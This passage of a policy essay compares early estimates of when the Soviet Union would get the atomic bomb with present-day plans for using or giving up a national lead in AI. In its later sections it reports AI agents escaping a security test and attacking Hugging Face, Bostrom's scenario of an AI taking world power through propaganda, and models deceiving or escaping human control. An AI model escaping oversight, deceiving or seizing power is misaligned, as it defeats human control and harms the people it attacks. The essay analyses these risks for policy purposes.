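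Groves was thinking of the factories when he argued in the spring of 1945 that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. His estimates varied more that autumn. In September, Asterisk recounts, he told the War Department it would take 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives 5 to 20 years, and in November he told the Senate 15 to 20 if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy.

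| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | In three or four years |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | In about six years |
| Groves | November 1945 | In 15 to 20 years |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | In five years |
| Planners of Pincher | 1946 | Around 1956 |
| Central Intelligence Group (the CIA from 1947) | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
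| Oppenheimer | April 1948 | Not "for a long time to come" |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | By January 1951 |

Stalin ordered his crash programme in August 1945, so Bush and Conant were almost exactly right if their four years began then.

Asterisk notes that people with more access to secret information tended to expect a longer monopoly. Groves fits this pattern, as does Oppenheimer, who later called his forecast "a bad guess". But Bush and Conant, who had supervised the whole wartime project, gave the shortest estimate in the table. Forecasts seem to have depended at least as much on what the forecaster considered difficult about building a bomb as on access to secrets.

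Many forecasters also didn't specify whether they were predicting a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile large enough for a war. "Five years" was a popular answer in both 1945 and 1948, so the predicted date moved from 1950 to 1953.

### The uranium shortage

The CIA's forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb became less accurate over time. Its analysts' first range, 1950 to 1953, was only slightly late, but over the next two years they moved towards 1953. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, attributes this mainly to their belief that the Soviet Union had too little uranium.

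In 1944 the United States tried to gain control of the world's uranium by setting up the Combined Development Trust with Britain to buy it abroad. The trust came to control 97 percent of the known supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo. But the known supply was a poor guide to how much uranium existed, because few people had looked for it before the war, when industry used it mainly as a yellow pigment.

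The richest ores were at least half uranium, but some of the ore the Soviet Union had to use contained only 1 or 2 percent. It had to process 25 to 50 times as much of this ore to get the same amount of metal. That was extremely expensive, but Stalin could force people to do it. Soviet physicists who followed the Red Army into Germany in 1945 found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide. By 1946 the Soviet Union was mining deposits in the Urals, and it also got ore from Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia.

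American analysts relied on pre-war geological surveys, which showed none of this. They also had better evidence. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making 500 kilograms of distilled calcium a day. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure is useful for extracting uranium metal, and nobody could think of another use for so much of it. In the summer of 1947 the source supplied shipping papers for three railway cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow where German scientists were producing uranium for the Soviet project.

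The analysts calculated that this calcium could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, enough to supply large reactors. But they considered that much production impossible because the surveys showed too little uranium in the ground, so they discounted the evidence from the calcium.

Their report of June 1947 estimated the date by comparison with the American project. It assumed that the Soviet Union had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans had first operated in December 1942. The Americans had tested their first bomb two years and seven and a half months later. Adding that interval to June 1947 gave January 1950, which the report called the "absolute lower limit".

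The analysts' method was better than their information, because they did not know that the first Soviet reactor had started in the last week of December 1946. Adding the American interval between first reactor and first test to that date gives early August 1949, about three weeks before the actual Soviet test. The close match is partly luck, because the two projects had different delays, but if the analysts had known about the reactor, their worst-case estimate would have been nearly exact.

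The CIA was looking for the wrong kind of reactor. The plutonium reactors of the 1940s needed a material to slow neutrons down, either graphite or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes how the CIA tracked Soviet heavy water production without knowing that the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor.

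### Oxcarts and the "atomic secret"

Groves continued to disparage Soviet industry in public, writing in the *Saturday Evening Post* in 1948 that comparing it with American industry was "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". Zaidi and Dafoe find that this view was common in government. A wartime joke in Washington held that the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. In 1946 the air force dismissed Berlin newspaper reports that the Soviet Union was copying the B-29 bomber. The following year, three of the copies flew in an air display over Moscow.

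Groves was right that the Soviet economy was poor and badly damaged, but he wrongly assumed that the Soviet government would spend on the bomb roughly what a normal government could afford. Stalin took industrial equipment from Eastern Europe and put the project ahead of the needs of his hungry population. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Vladislav Zubok's estimate that the Soviet programme cost more in absolute terms than the American one.

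The American public was confident for a different reason. Many people believed that a single "atomic secret", something like a formula, would keep the bomb American as long as nobody gave it away. Scientists kept explaining that most of the science was already public and that the hard part was industrial, but they had little success, partly because Groves and other opponents of international control kept talking about the secret. The most useful single fact, that a bomb could work at all, had been public since Hiroshima.

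### What secrecy achieved

Groves himself approved the most useful open publication about the bomb. On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, the government released a history of the project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Groves wanted to justify the money he had spent and to make clear what his scientists could discuss in public. The Smyth Report explained which methods the Americans had tried and, by leaving others out, hinted at which had failed. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

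Groves thought the Smyth Report would be of little use to the Soviets. But after the first edition he removed one passage, about an unexpected problem at Hanford, where a by-product of fission absorbed so many neutrons that it "poisoned" the reactors. Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed what was missing.

Congress took a much stricter approach in the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission and banned sharing information on atomic weapons and fissile material with any other country. It made no exception for Britain, although British scientists had helped start the American project and had worked at Los Alamos.

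This broke a promise few Americans knew about. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that "full collaboration" would continue after Japan's defeat. Roosevelt did not show the agreement to his advisers, and Truman later ignored it. In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

The law thus damaged relations with an ally and did little to slow the Soviet Union, whose agents had collected their most valuable material during the war. The dispute over the law also took up the time of many scientists who favoured international control. Zaidi and Dafoe quote Barton Bernstein's judgement that in 1946 these scientists put far more effort into keeping the army from running atomic energy at home than into studying the American plan for international control.

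### What the spies supplied

Truman told Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin showed little interest because he already knew about it. One of his sources was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had fled to Britain and joined Los Alamos with the British team.

Fuchs supplied the information for a detailed report on the plutonium bomb the Americans tested at Trinity. In a bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (1994), David Holloway writes that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, and Yuli Khariton, its chief weapon designer, based the first Soviet bomb on this report. When a Russian journal tried to publish it in 1992, the atomic ministry had the issue withdrawn because the report might still help other countries build a bomb.

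Kurchatov also received intelligence on other parts of the American project, so he knew which approaches were worth pursuing. A colleague's biography later praised his remarkable scientific intuition, but some of his insights had come from espionage.

Burr (2009), drawing on Holloway, estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Without it, the Soviet Union would probably have tested its first bomb in 1950 or 1951. That is roughly what Bethe and Seitz, Szilard, and the British committee had forecast without taking espionage into account.

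The stolen design did not save more time because Soviet workers still had to find the uranium, build the reactors and separate the plutonium, and those tasks determined how long the project took. Soviet physicists could also design bombs themselves. Their second bomb, an improved design tested in September 1951, was about twice as powerful as the first.

The CIA gave espionage no weight. Steury finds that in July 1950, five months after British police had arrested Fuchs, the agency still denied that the Soviets had benefited from spying on the Manhattan Project.

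### How the air force found the test

According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, Lavrentiy Beria telephoned Stalin with the news right after the explosion. Stalin, who had placed his own man at the site, replied, "I know already." He intended to keep the test secret so that the United States would not speed up its own programme, but he did not know that the Americans could detect it.

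On 3 September 1949 an American weather aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska with paper filters mounted outside to catch dust. Northrup and Rock, in an account for the CIA's classified journal, report that one filter gave 85 radioactive counts a minute, above the alert threshold of 50. The threshold had been 100 until 1 August, so the same reading would not have triggered an alert five weeks earlier. A second filter from the same flight gave 153, which was above both thresholds.

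This was the system's 112th alert, and the first 111 had natural causes. Over the next two weeks the air force sent out 92 special flights, which brought back more than 500 radioactive samples. Tracerlab, a Boston company, and the Los Alamos laboratory analysed the dust. Britain also sent up aircraft after the Americans warned that the cloud was about to pass north of Scotland.

The scientists could date the explosion because fission leaves a mixture of substances that decay at different, known rates. Suppose a bomb produces equal amounts of two substances, one that loses half its atoms every ten days and one that hardly changes in a month. If a sample contains four times as much of the slow one, the fast one has halved twice, so the explosion happened twenty days earlier. Such comparisons pointed to the last days of August. The dust also showed that the bomb had used plutonium.

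A panel under Bush, with Oppenheimer as a member, agreed that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. On 20 September, CIA analysts who had not followed the scientific work again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Some officials wanted to wait a few days for more analysis before announcing the test, but during a meeting on 23 September a caller warned that a rumour of it would be public within the hour. Truman announced that the United States had evidence of an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union "within recent weeks" (Truman Library, 1949).

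CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter told Congress in October that the agency had been wrong by only a few months. He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date the agency had thought a Soviet bomb possible, but the date it had considered most probable was wrong by almost four years.

The United States had come close to having no detection system. Nobody was responsible for one until September 1947, when Eisenhower gave the job to the air force but no money for it. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, helped get leftover Manhattan Project funds for the first trials. The air force then asked for $30 million, but the request was cut to $12 million and then to $6 million. In mid-September 1949, while laboratories were analysing the Soviet dust, the Pentagon's research board ordered a halt to spending on the system. The board's chairman reversed the order once he learned what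 the air force had found.

Without those flights, the United States might not have had firm evidence for years. The Soviet government had no plans to announce the test and did not carry out another until September 1951.

### More bombs and the hydrogen bomb

In October 1949 Truman approved a large expansion in the production of fissile material. The Joint Chiefs had asked for it before the Soviet test, but news of the test made their request much harder to refuse. The official count of American bombs rose from 170 in 1949 to 1,169 in 1953.

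After underestimating the Soviet programme, some officials began to overestimate it. An air force study of October 1949 claimed that Soviet bombers could already attack the north-western United States with atomic weapons, but Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of usable bombs even at the end of 1951. The CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb*, finished in April 1950, predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 100 bombs by 1953, and suggested that 200 bombs delivered on the right targets might knock the United States out of a war. The intelligence staffs of the State Department, army, navy and air force dissented from the paper, for different reasons.

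Strauss and the physicist Edward Teller wanted to go further and build a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission bomb to heat forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse. It can release hundreds of times as much energy as a fission bomb alone. Teller had been working on the idea since the war, but in 1949 nobody had a design that would work.

The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers under Oppenheimer, whether to start a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee met at the end of October 1949, and all eight members present advised against it. They doubted the design would work and expected the effort to take reactor capacity away from plutonium production. They also thought a weapon with no upper limit on its power would be useful mainly for killing civilians. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that such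 a bomb "should never be produced". They argued that the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its large stock of atomic bombs.

The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their opposition depended partly on what other countries did. They proposed that the United States invite all countries to pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge might work without inspectors, because a country would have to test a hydrogen bomb and others could probably detect the test. The air force had just shown that such detection was realistic. The pledge would have avoided much of the problem that had blocked agreement in 1946, although a country could still have done secret research and prepared everything except the test.

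Supporters of the hydrogen bomb answered that the Soviet Union would build one anyway. Truman agreed, and on 31 January 1950 he announced that work on it would continue. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1953.

Soviet scientists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948, so Truman's decision did not start their programme. Andrei Sakharov, one of its leading physicists, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. The Soviet Union therefore seems unlikely to have promised not to build the bomb, though the United States never asked it to.

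By then hardly anyone expected the talks on international control to achieve anything. The UN Atomic Energy Commission had suspended its work at the end of July 1949, a month before the Soviet test, and in November the General Assembly only asked the great powers to keep consulting each other. In *Can We Have International Control of Atomic Energy?*, Szilard (1950) complained that American representatives at the United Nations played "gramophone records" whenever the subject came up. In its April estimate, the CIA concluded that Soviet concerns about security and sovereignty probably ruled out any agreement on production that would satisfy the West.

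### What the right date would have changed

In September 1945 the War Department told Truman that the best-qualified experts expected a Soviet bomb in four to twenty years. The estimate appeared in *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs*, a memorandum Patterson wrote shortly before succeeding Stimson as secretary of war. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, at the low end of that range. Since Patterson expected the monopoly to end within twenty years at most, he wanted to approach Moscow about an agreement immediately.

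If officials had known that the monopoly would last four years, more of them might have agreed with him. Byrnes and Baruch would have had less reason to think they could wait for better terms, and might have offered to stop making bombs at an early stage of an agreement. This would probably not have been enough, because Stalin's objections to foreign inspectors had nothing to do with American forecasts.

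An accurate forecast would also have helped the people who favoured attacking first, but it would not have shown them where the Soviet plants were or given the air force more bombs.

If the United States had known earlier, it would most likely have armed sooner. It responded that way when it found out in 1949, and its bomb programme was so run-down in 1946 and 1947 that there was a lot of room to build it up earlier. It could have had a considerably larger arsenal by the time of the Berlin blockade. A faster start on the hydrogen bomb would have helped less, because Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam did not find a workable design until 1951.

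Officials could make some of these preparations without a correct forecast, as long as they were willing to plan for the earliest dates in the range. Strauss pushed for a detection system because he feared an "atomic Pearl Harbor", at a time when the CIA thought the Soviet Union would probably not test a bomb until 1953.

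## Plans for using a lead in AI that draw on the atomic history

The Truman administration never settled on a single policy for its atomic lead. Several people have tried to decide in advance what a country or company should do with a lead in AI. Some cite the 1940s, and all face choices like those Truman's officials faced.

### Bostrom's question about a singleton

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether a project that gained a decisive strategic advantage through AI would use it to form a singleton. His main historical example was the American monopoly, which he thought the United States could, in theory, have used to form one. It could have built up its arsenal as fast as possible, then threatened or carried out strikes on the industry of any country that started an atomic programme. Or it could have used its first few bombs as a bargaining chip to get a strong world authority,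 a United Nations without vetoes and with the only nuclear weapons. He cited Russell and von Neumann as advocates of the first course and treated the Baruch Plan as a version of the second.

The United States did not attack, and its offer failed. Bostrom thought the next leader might not be as restrained if it were an AI pursuing goals of its own, because human leaders hold back for reasons that may not apply to it. People care less about extra power once they have a lot of it, and they dislike risking what they already have. Many follow rules against certain acts regardless of the benefit. They may also be unsure whether their advantage is really decisive. And a small group that plans to rule the world has to worry that one of its members, or the soldiers it depends on, will turn against it.

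Using a lead in AI might also do much less harm than an atomic war in 1948, which would have killed millions of people. Bostrom imagined a leader so far ahead that it could disarm every other country at the press of a button, with hardly anyone hurt. He then imagined one that could persuade other countries to disarm through an extremely effective propaganda campaign for global unity. If the leader did this to set up a fair and representative world government, Bostrom was not sure there would be a good moral objection.

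There is at least one serious objection to Bostrom's example. People won over by a campaign that a superintelligence designed have not clearly consented, and if the new government turned out badly, nobody outside it would be strong enough to correct it. Bostrom would reply that a world of separate powers is also dangerous, because nobody can stop its arms races. Einstein had accepted the risk of a tyrannical world government for a similar reason, but he wanted the great powers to found it together, whereas the leader in Bostrom's example already has all the power when it decides how much to share.

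### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a less drastic use of a lead in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of AI chips, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use its lead to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share in the benefits of AI to every country that supported it (the "carrot"). As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and would eventually be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain. Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Cold War ended.

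Amodei compared the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the programme that Eisenhower announced in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. The precedent is awkward because the United States started sharing four years after it had lost the monopoly, when secrecy no longer kept the technology from its main rival. It also struggled to keep the technology peaceful. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water.

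A country outside the coalition would face an order of events similar to Baruch's schedule. The coalition would become militarily superior first, and the outsider would then have to trust it to share. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, rules that stop at the coalition's borders will not be enough. The institute wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification before the next major leap in AI, and a body with wider legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary.

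Anthropic, Amodei's company, has defended the coalition by arguing that the alternative is worse. In a paper on two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, it argues that the Chinese Communist Party is the government most able to use advanced AI to entrench authoritarian rule. It finds that democracies have a large lead in computing power, partly because of American export controls, but that Chinese models are not far behind in quality. It therefore advises the United States mainly to "avoid squandering our advantage".

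### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to attack any country that tries to gain a decisive lead in AI. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

They distinguish two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a country could subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed their infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps because its AI could locate every submarine and mobile launcher, or because it had an effective missile defence. A rival would want to stop a country from getting that far because the rival would be at the country's mercy if it succeeded, and would also be in danger if the country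 lost control of its AI.

Rivals would therefore try to disable the project, either covertly, by degrading its training runs, or openly, by attacking its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists. They advise a leader to keep competing in AI for economic and military strength but not to try for a monopoly. Both sides, they say, should make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let each other see some of what happens inside. Both should also keep AI chips away from terrorists, as governments have tried to do with uranium.

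The paper cites Russell as having proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. He usually proposed a conditional threat of war, which is closer to the paper's own recommendation, under which a country could avoid sabotage by abandoning its bid for a monopoly.

Sabotage is harder to time than nuclear retaliation. A country can retaliate once it knows it has been attacked, but a saboteur has to act before the rival's project succeeds, so it must know how far the project has got. A government that knew as little about a rival's AI as the CIA knew about the Soviet bomb could strike too late, or start a war by striking a project that was no threat. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that data centres are relatively easy to sabotage, and that clear warnings and some transparency would keep the threats stable. These measures would help a government predict how its rival would respond to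 sabotage, but would be less help in detecting a secret advance in software.

### A verified halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades, wants the leaders to stop instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a proposed treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence until someone knew how to build it safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI under the treaty.

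The treaty would limit the amount of computation that a developer may use to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Free |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

This is a low limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the treaty would allow.

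To enforce the limits, the coalition would track AI chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need roughly two years to reach the banned level, while a thousand hidden chips would need about 12 days. Inspectors would therefore have to find every cluster of a few hundred chips or more, but not every chip. However, 16 chips could pass the lower threshold in about a week, so the coalition would have trouble enforcing the approval rule for small runs.

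Better algorithms would let developers do more with the same computation, so the treaty would also ban some research. The coalition would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had hoped to avoid this kind of surveillance.

In other respects the treaty follows the consultants' approach. It controls a scarce physical ingredient, chips instead of uranium, and makes any unlicensed facility a violation, whatever its purpose. Its voting rules are very different from those in Baruch's plan. The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's governing council, and each could use its own intelligence services to check on the other. Neither would depend on a friendly majority at the United Nations, which the Soviet Union could not expect in 1946. Against countries that refused to cooperate, the coalition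 could use sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, disrupt their projects.

Scher and his co-authors admit that their treaty would give up the American lead, slow down useful technology and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They reject a halt by the United States alone because it might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years.

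Critics doubt that anyone could verify the treaty. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever carried on during a pause could inherit the lead. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, also finds traditional arms control ill-suited to human-level AI. It suggests an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses, but inspectors could not easily make that distinction in atomic energy.

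The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, adds that China knows it is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain from a slowdown that restrained only its rivals. The institute also thinks that counting and capping them works for weapons but not for a general-purpose technology like AI.

Scher and colleagues reply that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which only a few suppliers can make, so a cheat would have a lot to hide. They also argue that the United States would lose little by giving up its lead, because nobody can yet control what it is racing to build. The case for the treaty depends on this second argument, because winning the race would be no better than losing it unless the leader could learn to align superintelligence in the time its lead gave it. If it could, the treaty would sacrifice something very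 valuable.

### Letting others catch up

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, compares several possible American strategies and recommends Plan A, which would slow AI development without stopping it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and several companies in several countries then move towards it slowly and in public.

Its authors want the leader to give up its lead partly because they do not expect the lead to be long or the winner to slow down voluntarily. They also worry about what would happen if the winner's AI were aligned. For some months a tiny group, or even one person, would control the world's only superintelligent AI, and some of the options it gave them would amount to taking over the world. If dozens of companies had comparable systems, nobody would be in that position.

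Publishing all AI research would let others catch up and let governments see how far everyone had got. Bohr, who also wanted open science, never explained how to deal with cheats. Plan A would deter them with the threat of "mutually assured compute destruction", a regime in which countries could destroy each other's AI computing capacity.

The leader would take a much larger risk than Baruch proposed for the United States, which could have left his plan early with little loss. If the agreement collapsed, a country that had published its research could not take it back, and anyone with enough chips could use it.

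In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) explains the order of steps that he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project prefer. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate either Plan A or a treaty like MIRI's, rather than publishing first and hoping that China followed. If China was determined to race regardless, the United States would resume its research as slowly as it could without losing, and would look for ways to slow China down. This fallback, which Lifland calls Plan B, resembles what the United States did after 1946, except that the Truman administration never paused.

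### A Baruch Plan for AI

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a small campaign that began in 2024, wants the American and Chinese presidents to lead the way to a treaty under which a strong international body would prevent dangerous AI and share the benefits of safe AI. The coalition has suggested that countries negotiate the treaty in an assembly like the American constitutional convention of 1787, so that no single country could block it.

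The coalition named its campaign after the Baruch Plan, even though that plan failed, because it admires the scale of the American offer. Unlike Baruch's plan, the coalition's would have the second power, China, help lead the process instead of receiving a finished proposal. Einstein's 1945 plan gave the Soviet Union a similar role. But the convention is open to Niebuhr's objection that the American states of 1787 already had a great deal in common. China might also decline to attend if it could not block a treaty that restricted its most important industry.

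Before American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, recommended a smaller step. It wanted the two sides to tell each other their worries about losing control of AI and to start discussing how to moderate the speed of development, though it did not expect a treaty.

### Spending the lead on a waiting period

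By then Amodei also wanted to slow down, and gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been improving much faster since about that summer, largely because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in July a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

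He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to sustain a deception. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so he believed even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed to put outside evaluators inside AI companies, with roughly the same access as employees, as some bank supervisors have. He also proposed to coordinate the pace of development among democracies, and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

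At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for American legislation. Besides evaluators, risk assessments and outside testing, Amodei wanted a waiting period after a company trains a much stronger model. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, the company could not use the model to make future models more capable. A government agency could extend the period. The aim is to prevent models from building their successors faster than people can check them.

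A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much time this would gain. Suppose that a new model would double the speed of a company's research. During a 75-day wait, the researchers have to carry on with the old model, and they accomplish what they could have done in 37.5 days with the new one. The wait has therefore delayed them by 37.5 days. If the new model would have made them only 25 percent faster, the delay is 15 days. In general:

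*delay = length of wait × (1 − old research speed ÷ new research speed)*

The wait therefore delays progress most when AI is speeding up research most, which is when Amodei wants companies to be careful. Four models in a row that each doubled the speed of research would cause a delay of 150 days.

Using a more detailed model, Lifland estimates that if the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about 2 months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. Anthropic has promised to try a voluntary wait of 14 days, which would delay the same two milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks respectively if it continued. The company also postponed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, but Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities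 by only two or three days because the rest of the company's research continues.

A delay of five months would use up most of the six-month lead that MIRI estimated in 2025. Amodei wants to protect the lead in the meantime by keeping export controls on China. He opposes a pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and thinks it is possible to build it safely. According to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), he made one exception on 6 December 2026, for a global, verifiable pause that included China. *Anthropic CEO: No Halt Unless the Whole World Pauses AI Research* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that he thought such an agreement very unlikely, especially a lasting one, but worth attempting.

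David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large AI companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that make small custom models cannot. In September he had said that product liability, rather than a system of government approval, should discipline AI companies, and that they could slow down if they wanted to without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

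Sacks has a point about testing and audits, which could become expensive for small firms if Congress defined a frontier model too broadly. His criticism is much weaker against the waiting period, which would apply only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, and few small businesses train those. Liability works mainly after someone has been harmed and can sue, so it would do little about a model that a company used only inside its own laboratory. Amodei responds to the idea of voluntary restraint by saying that only a law can make every company comply. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, particularly those that anyone can download and modify.

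Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revised this to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States would need an agreement with China.

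### The nearest counterparts in the 1940s

None of these plans recommends a war like the one Orvil Anderson wanted. The plan by Hendrycks and colleagues comes closest, because its threats would work only if someone were willing to attack a data centre.

| Plan | Type | Nearest counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's singleton, 2014 | Offer, threat or attack | The Baruch Plan or Russell's ultimatum | AI might let the leader prevail with little bloodshed |
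| Amodei's coalition, 2024 | Threat and offer | Byrnes's diplomacy, followed by Baruch's offer | Friendly countries receive benefits before the main rival agrees |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Threat | Eliot's proposal to threaten Soviet atomic plants | The country that is behind can threaten the leader |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Offer | The Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Nobody develops the dangerous technology, not even an international body |
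| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Offer, backed by a threat | Bohr's proposal for open science | Each side could destroy the other's computing capacity |
| Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI | Offer | The Baruch Plan | The main rival helps to lead the negotiations |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Delay | The 1949 advice against a crash hydrogen bomb programme | The delay lasts for months, and the work then continues |

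Amodei treats a lead as allowing its holder to be cautious. Oppenheimer's committee took a similar view in 1949, just after the American monopoly ended.

### What Chinese official texts say

Most of these plans need China's cooperation, or at least its restraint. In the autumn of 2026, Chinese official publications discussed the dangers of AI more openly than before, though they did not endorse any of the plans.

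The most important text appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that AI might develop unexpected goals during an "intelligence explosion" and even threaten human survival, and that no country could manage such risks alone. Qing Yuan also complained that "individual countries", evidently the United States and its partners, had imposed repeated export controls and bypassed the United Nations to form exclusive clubs, and blamed them for the lack of trust holding back cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment.

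jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, quotes the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who considers this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The same post warns that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and points out that the essay does not call for slowing down.

Zhong (2026) had responded to the Hugging Face attack in July on the journal's website, in *Who Should Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* He presented the attack as a result of the American approach, which he thought left AI to the market and paid too little attention to safety. He also criticised the European Union for regulating so strictly that it hindered innovation. He wanted leading companies to develop AI prudently and governments to keep it under human control, but he firmly rejected giving up its development.

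*Qiushi*'s *Working Together to Build a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), a further article published on the website on 27 November, called for safety "red lines" that nobody may cross and for AI to remain under human control at all times. It said each country should be free to choose its own form of regulation. It also said countries should work through the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body founded in Shanghai that year, and that richer countries should help poorer ones with computing power and training.

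Like the Chinese texts, Gromyko in 1946 accused the United States of protecting a monopoly, defended national sovereignty, and agreed to a general principle of control without explaining how inspectors would check compliance. But he wanted to ban the American weapon immediately, while the Chinese texts do not ask anyone to stop building advanced AI. China also has less reason than the Soviet Union had to fear being outvoted at the United Nations, because many poorer countries there share its complaints about unequal access to technology.

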